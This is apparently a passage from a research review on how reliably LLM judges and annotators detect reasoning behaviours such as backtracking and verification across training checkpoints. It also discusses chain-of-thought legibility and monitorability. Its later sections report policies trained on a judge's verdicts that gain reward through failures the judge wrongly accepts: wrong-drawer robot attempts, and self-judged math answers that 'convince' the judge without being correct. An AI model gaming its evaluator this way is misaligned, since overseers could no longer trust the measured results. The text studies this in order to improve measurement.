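Zeng and colleagues also trained Mistral-7B, a smaller and older model than Mistral-Small-24B. GPT-4o found few behaviours in its responses at any checkpoint. Zeng and colleagues looked at the responses and found incoherent text in a mixture of languages, with many responses running to the length limit. They concluded that the model's reasoning had not really expanded, and took the flat behaviour curve as further support.

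That is a reasonable interpretation, but GPT-4o may also have missed checks in garbled text. The trained model's accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, rose from 21% to 75%, so it presumably wrote some coherent solutions. On OlympiadBench, the source of the labelled responses, its accuracy rose only from 2.4% to 4.1%. Human readers might disagree about whether such responses contain a check at all, which would make the true rate hard to establish. The next section covers experiments that vary a text's language and readability, which give some idea of how far an annotator's recall might fall.

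The curves for Qwen-2.5-7B and Qwen-2.5-32B were flat for a different reason. GPT-4o found many behaviours in their responses from the start, and the rates changed little even though each model's average accuracy rose by about 15 percentage points. The behaviours may not have changed much. But counting a behaviour only once per response could also have hidden an increase, because the rate can't rise much when most responses already contain the behaviour. The true rate could also have risen while GPT-4o's recall fell, as in the earlier hidden-rise example.

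The largest study is *The Illusion of Insight in Reasoning Models*, by d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro (2026). They looked for reasoning shifts, in which a model abandons one line of reasoning for another partway through a response, a behaviour close to backtracking. They trained copies of Qwen2.5-1.5B on mathematics, cryptic crosswords and a sliding-block puzzle called Rush Hour. At each of 20 checkpoints, they drew eight responses per problem at each of four temperatures (settings that control how random the output is). They also tested two larger models at ten checkpoints each, and collected more than one million responses in total.

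GPT-4o found a shift in about 6.3% of traces, and d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro conclude that shifts do not become more frequent with training. But their main tables combine the checkpoints, and their plots by training step show whether shifts improved accuracy, not how common they were. Training also improved the smaller model only modestly, raising its accuracy from 31% to 35% in mathematics and leaving it close to zero on Rush Hour. A flat rate of shifts in these runs is therefore limited evidence about runs in which a model improves much more.

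The level of the shift rate is also uncertain. For Qwen2.5-1.5B on mathematics at a temperature of 0.7, the main analysis gives 2.17%, while a comparison of detection methods gives 0.30%. For DeepSeek-R1 on the same problems, the main text gives a range of 0.00% to 0.25%, while an appendix table gives 4.70% to 5.17%. These differences are larger than many trends researchers might want to detect.

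### How strict detection rules can affect recall

D'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro designed their detector to avoid false positives. It works in four steps:

1. Keep only the first 4,096 characters of the model's reasoning.
2. Search for a cue from a long list that includes "wait", "actually", "instead" and "doesn't fit". If there is none, record no shift.
3. If there is a cue, ask GPT-4o whether the model made a material revision to its earlier reasoning.
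4. If GPT-4o's answer is uncertain or invalid, record no shift.

Because of the cue filter, recall is the share of real shifts that come with a listed cue multiplied by the share of those that GPT-4o accepts. Suppose GPT-4o always accepts 90% of shifts with a cue. Early in training, 4% of traces contain a shift and 80% of shifts have a cue. Later, 8% contain a shift, but only 40% of shifts have a cue because the model now more often starts a new calculation without one. Ignoring false positives, the flagged rate is 2.9% both times, although shifts have become twice as common. If training instead taught the model to write "wait" whenever it changed course, the flagged rate would rise even if the model changed course no more often than before.

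D'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro acknowledge that their detector can miss shifts that lack cue words, so they call their estimates conservative. This reasoning applies to the overall level of shifts, but a detector that undercounts at every checkpoint can still exaggerate a trend if it undercounts less at later ones.

Cue words can also come from the prompt. The crossword prompt includes a worked example in which the solver rejects a first attempt at the clue "Shoe liner at home on fish", writes "Re-evaluate as CHARADES" and reaches the answer INSOLE. One of the traces that d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro print as examples of detected shifts answers the same clue and repeats much of this passage almost word for word. The trace contains a cue and a revision, but the model appears to have copied both. If training changes how often a model copies its prompt, the number of such detections will change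 too.

The 4,096-character limit probably made little difference in mathematics, because the prompt and training settings capped responses at 750 tokens, or roughly 3,000 characters of English, so most would fit. It would matter much more with longer traces. In *Learn to Reason Efficiently with Adaptive Length-based Reward Shaping*, responses to AIME problems averaged about 16,000 tokens before training and 5,300 after one version of it. An annotator with that limit would read only the first 1,000 tokens or so, which is about 6% of an average response before training and 19% after. Its recall could rise considerably just because the responses were shorter.

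The 750-token limit may also have made shifts less common, since a model can reach the limit before it changes its approach. This would be a real effect on behaviour, not an annotation error, but the low rate may not apply to models that write longer outputs.

The rule for uncertain answers makes recall depend on GPT-4o's confidence. If GPT-4o is less sure about terse or garbled responses, it will miss more shifts at checkpoints where such responses are common. If the writing of the model being trained became clearer over time, recall would rise and could create a false upward trend. D'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro recorded GPT-4o's confidence for each trace, so counting the uncertain answers at each checkpoint would be an easy way to look for this problem.

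### Agreement between prompts

To test their annotator, d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro wrote five versions of the GPT-4o prompt and applied them to 500 mathematics responses from each of four stages of training. They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa (κ), which adjusts for the agreement expected by chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A value of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more agreement than chance.

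| Stage | Observed agreement | κ | 95% interval for κ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 98.3% | 0.655 | 0.507 to 0.775 |
| Step 500 | 98.6% | 0.759 | 0.606 to 0.863 |
| Step 1,000 | 98.8% | 0.770 | 0.631 to 0.868 |
| End of training | 98.8% | 0.719 | 0.526 to 0.848 |

The intervals overlap heavily, so these results do not clearly show that GPT-4o became more or less consistent during training. The intervals are also wide enough that a fairly large change could have gone undetected.

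Kappa is much lower than the observed agreement because shifts are rare. When two prompts each label nearly every trace negative, they agree most of the time by chance. The figures in the table imply that chance agreement was about 94% to 96%, and therefore that each prompt flagged roughly 2% to 3% of the traces at every stage. This supports the claim that the flagged rate did not rise much. But that is only about 11 to 15 flagged traces per stage, too few to distinguish a 2% rate from a 3% rate.

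Agreement between prompts does not show that the labels are correct. All five prompts express the same rule, run on the same model and require an explicit cue, so they are likely to make many of the same mistakes. Suppose 30 of 500 traces contain a shift, 12 of those 30 have a cue, and every prompt flags only those 12. Kappa is 1, but recall is 40%. If at a later stage 30 of 500 traces still contain a shift, but 24 of them have a cue and every prompt flags only those 24, kappa is still 1. Recall rises to 80% and the flagged rate doubles, although the true rate has not changed.

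### Comparison with human readers

D'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro also asked six volunteers to label 20 traces. GPT-4o agreed with the majority on 18 of them, with a kappa of 0.794. These figures are possible only if both disagreements went in the same direction, with GPT-4o either missing two shifts that the majority saw or flagging two traces in which the majority saw none. In the first case, its recall was 78% or 85%, depending on how many traces contained a shift. In the second, its false-positive rate was 15% or 22%. The published figures are consistent with all four rates.

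They do imply that the majority saw a shift in 7 to 13 of the 20 traces, a far higher proportion than GPT-4o found in ordinary mathematics responses. Including many positive cases is a sensible way to test recall with few traces. But these traces may be easier or harder than typical ones, so the error rates may not apply to typical traces. A false-positive rate of 15%, for example, could not apply to ordinary mathematics responses if GPT-4o flags only 2% or 3% of them. D'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro do not divide the results by checkpoint, and 20 traces would be too few for that to be useful. A later section calculates how many traces a sound check needs.

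The human labels were themselves uncertain, as two volunteers agreed on only 70% of traces on average, with a kappa of 0.42. Their instructions also differed from GPT-4o's. The volunteers were told to look for a real change of method, with or without a cue word, and to ignore small corrections. GPT-4o required a cue word but could accept the correction of a contradiction. In one trace that the detector accepted, the model calculates an angle of −40°, notes that the angle should be positive and answers 40. Under the volunteers' instructions, this would probably count as a minor fix. If such corrections became more common during training, GPT-4o could flag a larger share of traces while the rate under the human definition stayed the same.

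In a separate check of the cue filter, human readers looked at 100 mathematics responses from Qwen2.5-1.5B that contained no cue words and found no qualifying shifts. This is the only check in the four studies designed to find cases the annotator had missed.

If readers find no cases in 100 randomly chosen traces without a cue, the true rate among such traces could still be as high as about 3%, at 95% confidence. Nearly all the mathematics responses seem to lack a cue, so up to about 3% of all responses could contain a shift that the filter missed. The detector flagged only 2.17% in the main analysis, so its recall could be as low as about 43% even if every flag was correct. Checking whether the filter missed a similar share throughout training would require a separate sample from each checkpoint.

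### Validation practice compared

| Study | Annotator | Traces | Checkpoints | Reported trend | Check on the labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zeng and colleagues | GPT-4o | OlympiadBench responses from a range of open models | Evaluation every 5 steps | Verification and backtracking from near 0% to about 50% in Mistral-Small-24B; little change in some other models | Reading of flagged responses, without counts or error rates |
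| d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro | Cue filter, then GPT-4o | Over 1 million responses to mathematics problems, crosswords and Rush Hour | 10 or 20 per run | No rise in reasoning shifts | Agreement between five prompts at four stages; human labels for 20 traces; human reading of 100 traces without cues |
| *Learn to Reason Efficiently with Adaptive Length-based Reward Shaping* | GPT-4.1-mini | 480 responses to AIME 2024 problems | Throughout training; number not given | Backtracking from over 30% to just above 10% of labels | Comparison with keyword counts |
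| Tan and colleagues | GPT-4o | Responses to AIME 2025 problems | Throughout training; number not given | All four behaviours rise, faster under DSRL than GRPO | None described |

None of the four studies reports recall and a false-positive rate against human labels for each checkpoint. D'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro come closest, but their human checks cover only mathematics responses and give no results by checkpoint. Their comparison by stage measures only consistency.

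None of the four trained a model to use tools either, but *Apriel-Reasoner* did so to a limited extent. It planned for single-step function calls to make up 10% of training attempts, alongside mathematics, code, logic puzzles and instruction following. In the first logged period, function calls made up 20.5% of completed attempts, and logic puzzles made up 5.7% instead of the planned 15%. Adjusting the sampling soon brought the shares into line with the plan.

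This could matter to anyone who labels attempts taken directly from training. Suppose 40% of attempts in every domain contain verification, and the annotator makes no false positives but has a recall of 40% on function calls and 80% elsewhere. As the share of function calls falls from 20.5% to 10%, the flagged rate rises from 28.7% to 30.4%. The effect is small, and using the same evaluation problems at every checkpoint would remove it.

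Using a fixed set of problems would not remove the effect of changes in the responses, which became 30% to 50% shorter in *Apriel-Reasoner*. With search agents like those Jin and colleagues studied, the annotator may also mistake retrieved text for the agent's own reasoning, and has more chances to do so if the agent learns to search more often.

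## Experiments on how style, length, language and readability affect annotators

Most evidence on how a text's form affects an annotator's errors comes from experiments with judges, language models that grade an answer or choose the better of two. A good experiment changes the form of a text but not what the judge has to assess, so any change in the verdict must come from the form.

Many of these experiments measure only preferences, which are weak evidence about recall. A judge that too often picks the longer of two answers might still identify every real case of backtracking in a short trace.

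### Cue words

The Chinese company DeepSeek trained its reasoning model DeepSeek-R1-Zero with reinforcement learning alone, skipping the usual stage of learning from worked examples. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes a sudden increase in the model's use of "wait" during training and treats it as a distinct change in how the model reasons. In the paper's example, an intermediate version of the model is solving an equation with nested square roots. It writes "Wait, wait. Wait.", announces an "aha moment" and starts over, repeating its initial squaring step. The example ends before showing whether the model changed its approach.

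Lee, Queen and Zou (2026), in *ReasonOps*, looked at what usually follows such words. They collected 44,662 traces from 12 reasoning models and grouped passages by the first three words of their opening sentence. One group begins with phrases like "wait no" and "wait let me". Claude Sonnet 4.6 read 1,294 passages from this group, all from answers to graduate-level science questions, and judged how far the model had changed course:

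- In 85.4%, the model rechecked a single calculation, fact or claim.
- In 12.8%, it reopened one part of the problem.
- In 1.6%, it replaced its overall strategy.

Claude's labels may contain errors. If they are roughly right, an annotator that counted every "wait" as a change of approach would usually be wrong, and its false-positive rate for backtracking would rise as the word became more common. Many of those passages would be verification instead.

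Lee and colleagues also found that each model has a distinctive style. A classifier using the opening phrases and the order of the different kinds of passage identified which of the 12 models had written a trace 79.9% of the time, compared with 8.3% by chance. Annotation error rates measured on one model's traces may therefore not hold for another's. The study compared finished models, so it does not show how much style changes between checkpoints of a single run.

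Empty cue words can also change a judge's verdict. In *Towards Evaluating Fake Reasoning Bias in Language Models*, Wang, Tang and colleagues (2025) asked 17 models, including GPT-4o, o1 and GPT-5, to choose between two answers. The better answer always came first, and the researchers inserted a phrase such as "wait wait" or "Let me think" before the second. On questions of fact, accuracy typically fell by 2% to 9%. On sets of human preferences, the average drop reached 10% to 15% in the worst cases, and o1's accuracy fell from 0.79 to 0.65. *Assessing Judging Bias in Large Reasoning Models* (Wang, Lou and colleagues, 2025), which has the same lead author, reports an earlier experiment in which such a phrase also made judges favour the later answer.

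These results concern choices between answers and don't measure recall or false positives for a behaviour. The worse answer always came second, so the phrase may only have drawn attention to whatever followed it. But the phrase had no content, and the verdicts still changed. An annotator could therefore plausibly label "let me double-check" as verification when no check follows, though the results don't show how often this would happen.

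It is unclear whether a reasoning model would make a safer annotator. In the 17-model experiment, standard models kept their original choice about 10% more often than reasoning models of similar size, although GPT-5 was among the most robust models overall. *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges* (2025) reports the opposite for other biases, finding that judges that reasoned first were less swayed by the length or order of the answers.

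In *Measuring Reasoning Trace Legibility*, Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito (2026) tested Gemini 2.5 Flash as an annotator by comparing the backtracking steps it marked in 60 traces with those marked by two people.

| Problems | Traces | κ for any backtracking | κ for the exact count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics | 30 | 0.745 | 0.267 |
| Graduate-level science | 15 | 0.800 | 0.552 |
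| Connections, a word-grouping puzzle | 15 | 0.623 | 0.145 |

Agreement was lowest on Connections, where models try many groupings and often write "wait" or "alternatively". In the most extreme trace, a human annotator marked 55 backtracks and Gemini marked 4. Roytburg and colleagues suggest that Gemini ignored new ideas that the model rejected immediately. If all 55 human marks were correct, Gemini found at most 7% of the backtracks in that trace, but it would still have correctly labelled the trace as containing backtracking. This kind of error would badly distort a plot of the average number of backtracks per trace but might not affect a plot of the share of traces with backtracking.

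Here the traces contained many cue words and Gemini missed backtracks, whereas the experiments with inserted phrases suggest a risk of false alarms. Which error is more common probably depends on the annotator and its instructions. Gemini's prompt listed "But", "Wait" and "Hmm" among the signs of backtracking, yet Gemini counted fewer backtracks than the human annotators in most of the disagreements on Connections. Kappa does not separate misses from false alarms, and 15 traces are too few to show that Gemini was less accurate on the puzzles than on the science questions.

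### Length

DeepSeek-R1-Zero's responses lengthened steadily over 10,400 training steps, with a jump at step 8,200, when the researchers doubled the maximum length from 32,768 to 65,536 tokens. In some of the training runs described earlier, responses got shorter. If length affects an annotator's errors, it could therefore bias a measured trend in either direction.

*Can Large Language Models Detect Errors in Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning?* (He, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes DeltaBench, a test that reports results by length. It contains 1,236 traces from three reasoning models, averaging about 4,400 tokens. People split the reading by section and marked the sections that contained errors. Language models then read each trace and tried to list all the faulty sections. Their F1 score, which combines recall and precision, was clearly lower on traces of 4,000 to 7,000 tokens than on traces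 of 1,000 to 3,000.

He and colleagues suggest that the models found it harder to maintain recall and precision in longer responses. That is plausible, but F1 can fall even when recall and the false-positive rate stay the same. Suppose a model finds half of the faulty sections and wrongly flags 10% of the sound ones. In a response with 2 faulty sections out of 8, it makes on average 1 correct flag and 0.6 false ones, for an F1 of about 0.56. In a response with 2 faulty sections out of 24, it makes on average 1 correct flag and 2.2 false ones, and F1 drops to about 0.38. The published scores by length do not show which explanation is right.

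The traces also differed in ways other than length. Harder problems tend to produce longer traces, and the errors in those traces may be subtler. Adding harmless text to the same traces would isolate the effect of length better.

Overall scores were low, with a recall of 57% and a precision of 37% for GPT-4-turbo, the best model, and 37% and 32% for GPT-4o. These scores are not a good estimate of accuracy on behaviour labels. Finding a mistake in a calculation often means redoing it, but an annotator can recognise an attempted check without knowing whether the check is correct. The models are also much weaker than those available now.

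DeltaBench also tests process reward models, which score each section in turn instead of reading the whole trace and then listing errors. Their F1 scores were lower overall but changed less with trace length. Splitting traces into sections might also make an annotator's performance on each section vary less with trace length, though longer traces would still accumulate more false alarms.

The DeltaBench annotators also recorded whether each section changed strategy or contained reflection. He et al. used these labels to describe the reasoning models. The labels could also be used to test directly how recall and false positives for these behaviours vary with length.

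### Language

DeepSeek-R1-Zero sometimes mixed English and Chinese in one response. DeepSeek attributes this to the base model's training on several languages, especially those two. When training the successor, DeepSeek-R1, it added a reward equal to the share of words in the target language. This made the reasoning easier to read but slightly reduced performance. Language mixing can therefore increase during a run that rewards only correct answers, but decrease if the run also rewards language consistency.

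Judges can give different verdicts on the same answer in different languages, as Fu and Liu found in *How Reliable is Multilingual LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025). They tested five models on five tasks, using parallel texts in a total of 25 languages. Every answer was the dataset's reference answer, so a judge should have accepted them all. The share it accepted is its recall for correct answers. With no incorrect answers, the experiment can't measure false positives.

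Fu and Liu measured consistency with Fleiss' kappa, a version of kappa for more than two raters, treating each language as a rater. Kappa for yes-or-no verdicts averaged 0.24 across the models and tasks. On mathematics problems, GPT-4o accepted 85% of the answers and had a kappa of 0.24. These figures imply that it gave the same verdict in two languages about 80% of the time, compared with 74% expected by chance.

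In the other 20% of comparisons, GPT-4o accepted the answer in one language and rejected it in the other. If these disagreements were split evenly between the two languages, recall would be the same in both and language would not affect a trend. If GPT-4o always favored the same language, recall would differ by 20 percentage points. Low consistency shows that language affects individual labels, but we would need recall for each language to know how it affects a rate.

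Agreement was much lower for some language pairs than for others. Verdicts tended to agree more between English and other European languages, with kappas of 0.30 to 0.61 for Spanish and German on a question-answering task. For Telugu and English, one judge's kappa on the mathematics problems was only 0.002. Neither a larger model nor multilingual training reliably improved agreement. Asking GPT-4o to explain its grade raised its kappa on question answering from 0.25 to 0.32, so annotation prompts that require a supporting example may also help a little.

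Comparing a model judge's labels with human labels tests accuracy more directly. *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge in Multilingual Settings and for Low-Resource Languages* (2026) reviews a study by Watts and colleagues in which the average kappa between people and a model judge was 0.49 for choices between two answers and 0.31 for grades of single answers. Agreement on single answers was particularly low in Bengali and Odia. The people and the judge still ranked the chatbots similarly, with a rank correlation of 0.76. Poor individual labels can produce a good ranking if the errors affect every chatbot about equally, but this may not hold for checkpoints that differ in language.

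Fu and Liu did not test reasoning that switches language partway through, as DeepSeek-R1-Zero's did. An annotator might handle each language well and still miss a check that begins in one and ends in the other. How much error this could cause depends on how many traces are mixed. Suppose recall is 80% on English traces and 60% on mixed ones, and 10% of the traces with the behaviour are mixed. Overall recall is then 78%. With a true rate of 40% and no false positives, mixing lowers the flagged rate from 32% to 31.2%. Occasional mixing therefore can't explain a large trend by itself, but a change that affects nearly every trace, such as greater length, might.

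### Readability

DeepSeek also describes DeepSeek-R1-Zero's reasoning as hard to read, but readability is difficult to separate from language. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2025) uses a language model to score legibility, with a scoring guide that lowers the score when reasoning leaves the language of the prompt. A clear explanation in Chinese can therefore score zero if the prompt was in English. A falling legibility score during training could mean that the model was writing nonsense or writing well in another language, and these may affect an annotator quite differently.

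A dispute over the legibility of DeepSeek-R1's reasoning shows another way to misread such scores. *Reasoning Models Sometimes Output Illegible Chains of Thought* (Jose, 2025) reported that the model often produced text that people could not follow. In *R1 CoT illegibility revisited*, the blogger nostalgebraist repeated the experiment with the same code but a different hosting provider. In both runs, the model answered 100 graduate-level science questions three times each, and GPT-4o scored the reasoning, giving higher scores to less legible text.

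| | Original host | New host |
|---|---|---|
| Mean illegibility score | 4.31 | 2.28 |
| Responses scoring 5 or more | 34.9% | 0.5% |
| Responses scoring 7 or more | 20.3% | 0% |
| Correct answers | 36.6% | 40.5% |
| Incorrect answers | 40.3% | 28.8% |

The model was supposedly identical, so most of the illegibility probably came from a fault in how the original host ran it, not from reinforcement learning. The accuracy results support this. On the questions with the least legible original responses, 78% of the original answers were incorrect, compared with 48% of the new host's answers. Jose found the criticism convincing and agreed that the paper lacked good evidence for some of its conclusions.

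Jose also mentioned feedback that GPT-4o had given too high an illegibility score to some reasoning that was readable but hard to follow. If a model's reasoning becomes more advanced during training, scores from such a grader could show readability declining when only the difficulty has changed.

Researchers comparing checkpoints should generate all the traces with the same software and settings, because a change in hosting could alter both the text and the annotator's errors. Sampling temperature also affects the text. DeepSeek lowered it from 1 to 0.7 in a later stage of training because higher values produced incoherent text.

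Some garbled reasoning may still result from training. A commenter on the forum post *The unintelligibility is ours* quotes OpenAI's o3 model writing "disclaim disclaim synergy customizing illusions" and suggests that its language drifted because nothing rewarded it for writing like a person. That is a reasonable guess, but a single phrase doesn't show how common such text is or when in training it appeared.

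Reasoning can also be coherent but too compressed for a weaker reader. Roytburg and colleagues gave two small language models progressively longer parts of reasoning traces and measured how often they could reach the right answer. GPT-OSS-120B solved 82% of the problems, the most of the 12 models that wrote the traces. Its traces were fairly concise, but they ranked 11th for how well they helped the small models, even though the comparison used only problems it had solved.

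An annotator might likewise overlook a check that a capable model compresses into a few symbols. However, finishing a solution is a different task from labelling one, and the small models were much weaker than a typical annotator, so this experiment does not estimate recall. The work on DeepSeek-R1 does not either, because it measured the traces' readability, not whether an annotator could find behaviours in them. A useful test would compare labels on traces that are known to contain the same behaviour but differ in readability.

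### Confident tone and human labels

Judges are also sensitive to signs of authority. Wang, Lou and colleagues added statements to incorrect answers to make them appear to have expert support. The average accuracy of five judges on factual questions fell by 11 to 17 percentage points, depending on the subject. On one human preference dataset it rose by 8 points, and on the other three it barely changed. The experiment tested which answer a judge prefers, so it does not show that confident writing hides behaviours from an annotator.

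Human readers have a similar weakness. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) instructed language models to write more or less assertively, or in simpler or more complex language. They collected 1,500 responses and asked paid online workers to mark errors in them. Changing the tone might also have changed how many errors the responses contained, so the researchers carefully labelled 300 examples for each type of error themselves.

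The workers reported fewer factual errors than the researchers did, and the gap was larger for assertive responses. This is some evidence about recall, because people who report too few errors overall must miss more than they wrongly add. But Hosking and colleagues compared overall rates, which do not measure recall directly. Their own labels are a better reference than the workers', though still imperfect.

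Tone even reversed one comparison. The workers reported more factual errors in cautious responses than in ordinary ones, whereas the researchers found fewer. Hosking and colleagues noticed that the cautious responses tended to be shorter and so made fewer claims that could be wrong. If a model had become more cautious during training, the workers' labels would have shown factual errors rising when they were actually falling.

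The researchers found fewer factual errors in complex responses, but the workers' estimates did not change significantly. The workers also wrongly perceived assertive and complex responses as less repetitive. Neither tone nor complexity made a significant difference for contradictions or irrelevant material, so the effect of style depends on what people are asked to find.

There is preliminary evidence that training can make models more assertive. Llama 2 13B Chat, which was trained on a large amount of human preference data, wrote more assertively than the other models tested at the same level of rated quality. The models also differed in other ways, so this comparison does not isolate the effect of training. Most of the behaviour studies used rewards for correct answers instead of human preferences.

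Recognising a factual error often requires outside knowledge, whereas a reader can look for a check or a change of approach in the trace itself. Human labels for behaviours may therefore depend less on tone. But a hurried reader could accept "I have carefully verified this result" as verification. If the annotator made the same mistake, its labels would match the human labels at every checkpoint, even as the model learned to use the phrase more often without checking anything.

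## Measurements of a fixed judge while the judged model trains

The experiments on style and length changed texts on purpose, whereas training changes a model's outputs in many ways at once. Tracking an annotator's error during training requires a source of truth that doesn't depend on the annotator, such as a robot simulator's record of where every object ended up or the known answer to a mathematics problem. Several recent studies use such sources to measure a judge's errors as the policy (the model or controller being trained) changes.

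Some of these studies use the judge only for measurement. Its error rate can change because training alters what the policy produces, but its mistakes don't affect training. In others, the judge's verdicts supply the reward or select the training data, so training also favours outputs the judge wrongly accepts. Most behaviour studies keep the annotator outside the reward, but a bonus like the one Jin and colleagues used makes the annotator part of the reward if its labels decide which outputs get the bonus.

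### A judge that only watches

Guan and colleagues simulated a robot arm placing a 4 cm cube in a tray. A scripted controller moves the arm, and training adjusts the probabilities of its settings, such as where it carries the cube, how far it lowers it and whether it lets go. In each round the controller makes 100 attempts in new scenes. The researchers then fit the next round's probabilities to the settings used in only those attempts that succeeded according to the simulator.

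The judge, a vision-language model (Qwen3.8-27B), judges whether the robot completed its instruction from the final image taken by a low camera in front of the tray. The judge model, prompt, camera and acceptance threshold stay the same throughout, and the verdicts do not affect training. The main failure of interest is a hover, in which the gripper still holds the cube more than 6 mm above the tray floor.

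Guan and colleagues compared this training with two controls. One kept sampling from the original, untrained settings. The other refitted the probabilities to all attempts, successful or not. They ran each version 20 times with different random seeds, and the table gives the averages for rounds 1 to 5.

| | Untrained | Refitted to all attempts | Trained on true successes |
|---|---|---|---|
| True success | 66.8% | 66.7% | 97.0% |
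| Hovers, as a share of attempts | 15.9% | 17.6% | 1.8% |
| Accepted hovers, as a share of attempts | 5.0% | 7.2% | 0.9% |
| Share of hovers that the judge accepted | 31.1% | 41.4% | 50.0% |
| Share of hovers below the tray rim | 31.3% | 45.7% | 52.6% |

Training greatly improved the robot's performance, and the judge accepted fewer hovers in total. But it accepted half of the hovers that remained, compared with 31.1% without training, a difference of 18.9 percentage points (95% interval 9.7 to 28.1). If we treat a rejection as a flag, the judge's recall for hovers fell from about 69% to 50%, although the judge had not changed.

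This fall in recall would barely have distorted a plot of hovers. Over 10,000 attempts per group, the number of hovers the judge caught fell from 1,095 to 89, while the true number fell from 1,592 to 175. The plot would show a twelvefold decline instead of a ninefold one. In the earlier decomposition, the recall term contributes only 0.3 points of the 10.1-point fall because it is weighted by the later true rate, which was low. If hovers had stayed at 15.9% of attempts while recall fell by the same amount, the judge would have caught about a quarter fewer of them, and the plot would have shown a false improvement.

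### What the tray rim hides

The rim stands 20 mm above the tray floor. When the robot holds the cube above the rim, the camera can see the gap beneath it. When the cube is lower, the front wall can hide the gap, and the cube looks as if it is resting in the tray.

Guan and colleagues tested this explanation with a separate set of images from 40 scenes, each with four hovers above the rim and four below it. The judge accepted 0 of the 160 higher hovers and 148 of the 160 lower ones. The result depended on the camera angle. The judge accepted no hovers at either height in images taken from directly overhead, but it accepted all 160 lower hovers and 85 of the higher ones in images taken from an oblique angle.

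The main experiment shows the same pattern. In the untrained group, the judge accepted 86% of hovers below the rim and 6% of the others. At those rates, it would accept 47.8% of hovers in the trained group, where 52% were below the rim. With all runs pooled, it accepted 49.1%, up from 31.2% in the untrained group. The change in case mix therefore accounts for nearly all of the rise. Two height bands are a coarse division, so acceptance may also vary within each.

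An earlier test of the same judge had missed the problem. All the hovers in that test were above the rim, and the judge accepted none of them, so the researchers classified this combination of judge, task and camera as having no blind spot. In a later training experiment with the same combination, hovers made up 81% of the failures that the judge accepted. The first test had measured the judge correctly, but only on a kind of hover that was easy to reject.

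### Why refitting alone had an effect

Refitting to all attempts raised the judge's acceptance of hovers by 10.3 points (interval 5.2 to 15.4) without making the robot more successful. Selecting true successes added another 8.6 points (1.4 to 15.8). More than half of the total change therefore came from refitting, not from learning the task.

The shape of the fitted distribution is a partial explanation. The original controller chose heights evenly between 4 and 50 mm, whereas the refitting used a log-normal curve, which favours lower values. Guan and colleagues calculate that this change alone raises the share of commanded heights below 20 mm from 35% to 41%.

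Selecting successes may further reduce the height of hovers, the attempts in which the gripper fails to open, because the controller uses the same height settings whether or not it lets go of the cube. Successful placements tend to be low, so training on them lowers hovers too. The software capped the probability of letting go at 98%, so some hovers remained. Guan and colleagues consider this explanation for the lower height plausible, but have not tested what happens without the cap or with separate height settings.

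A language model has no such height setting, so we can learn little about reasoning traces from the size of the effect. The result is also specific to one combination of judge, task and camera. The trained group produced only 4 to 15 hovers per run, and the researchers designed this version of the experiment after seeing earlier results. The experiment does show that a fixed judge can become worse at detecting a failure even when training never uses its verdicts. Something similar could happen with text, as the earlier example of written and silent checks shows.

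### When the judge selects the training data

In an earlier set of 20 runs with the same judge, tray and camera, Guan and colleagues also let the judge choose which attempts to train on. It accepted 48% of hovers, 2.5 points lower than when the simulator chose, with an interval from 8.8 points lower to 3.8 points higher. Letting the judge choose therefore had no detectable effect on its error rate in this setting.

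A smaller judge, Qwen3-VL-8B, did much more damage. From the same camera, it had accepted all 17 test images of a cube lying on the table behind the tray. When it selected the training data, 15.4% of the final attempts ended with the cube there. The researchers then shuffled its verdicts among the true successes and, separately, among the true failures. This kept the number of mistakes in each round's batch the same but removed their connection to particular outcomes. With shuffled verdicts, only 1.2% of the final attempts ended with the cube behind the tray, and success rose from 75.8% to 92.8%. The damage therefore depended much more on which failures the judge accepted than on how many. Across eight combinations of judge, task and camera, shuffling clearly reduced the failures of interest in four, and the other four results were inconclusive.

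*CriticHack* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2026) compares a fixed judge's score with the true outcome as the reward for training a robot to open the middle drawer. The robot's main error was opening the upper drawer instead. With rewards from the fixed judge, Robometer, which scores camera images, success rose by 10.2 points from 17.2%, and wrong-drawer failures rose by 10.9 points from 14.1%. With rewards from the simulator's record, success rose by 13.9 points and wrong-drawer failures by 1.6, which is within the margin of error.

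Before training, Robometer's average score was 0.64 for successes, 0.61 for wrong-drawer failures and 0.32 for all attempts, because most failures made little progress and scored poorly. Reward training initially makes outcomes more common if they score above the average of the attempts they can replace. Both successes and wrong-drawer failures therefore increased, even though Robometer scored the wrong-drawer failures slightly lower. An annotator that rewards verification could likewise encourage both real checks and passages that merely resemble them.

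Other failures became rarer under both rewards, so wrong-drawer failures rose from 17% of all failures to 34% when Robometer supplied the reward and to about 23% when the simulator did. The mix of failures affects AUROC, a common measure of a judge's quality that gives the probability that it scores a random success above a random failure. Before training, Robometer's AUROC was 0.85 overall but only 0.54, barely better than chance, for successes against wrong-drawer failures. If its AUROC for each kind of failure stayed the same, the new mixes would lower its overall AUROC to about 0.78 with Robometer as the reward and 0.83 with the simulator.

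### Language models trained on a judge's verdicts

Mathematics problems allow the same comparison for text. *More Convincing, Not More Correct* (Zhou, 2026) describes an experiment in which Qwen3-4B answered GSM8K problems, judged its own answers without seeing the solutions, and was trained to prefer the answers it had accepted. The instructions suppressed most of its reasoning, which kept accuracy low. The share of answers the judge accepted rose from 72% to 94%, while true accuracy stayed at about 20%.

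Zhou also had other models judge the answers but did not use their verdicts in training. The table shows one of the three runs. Zhou reports each judge's false-positive rate and its J. Adding the two gives recall, which here is the share of correct answers the judge accepts.

| Judge | False-positive rate, before | After | Recall, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, used in training | 65% | 91% | 96% | 97% |
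| Qwen3-8B | 59% | 83% | 95% | 94% |
| Qwen3-14B | 57% | 77% | 95% | 93% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 76% | 92% | 97% | 97% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 48% | 57% | 75% | 65% |

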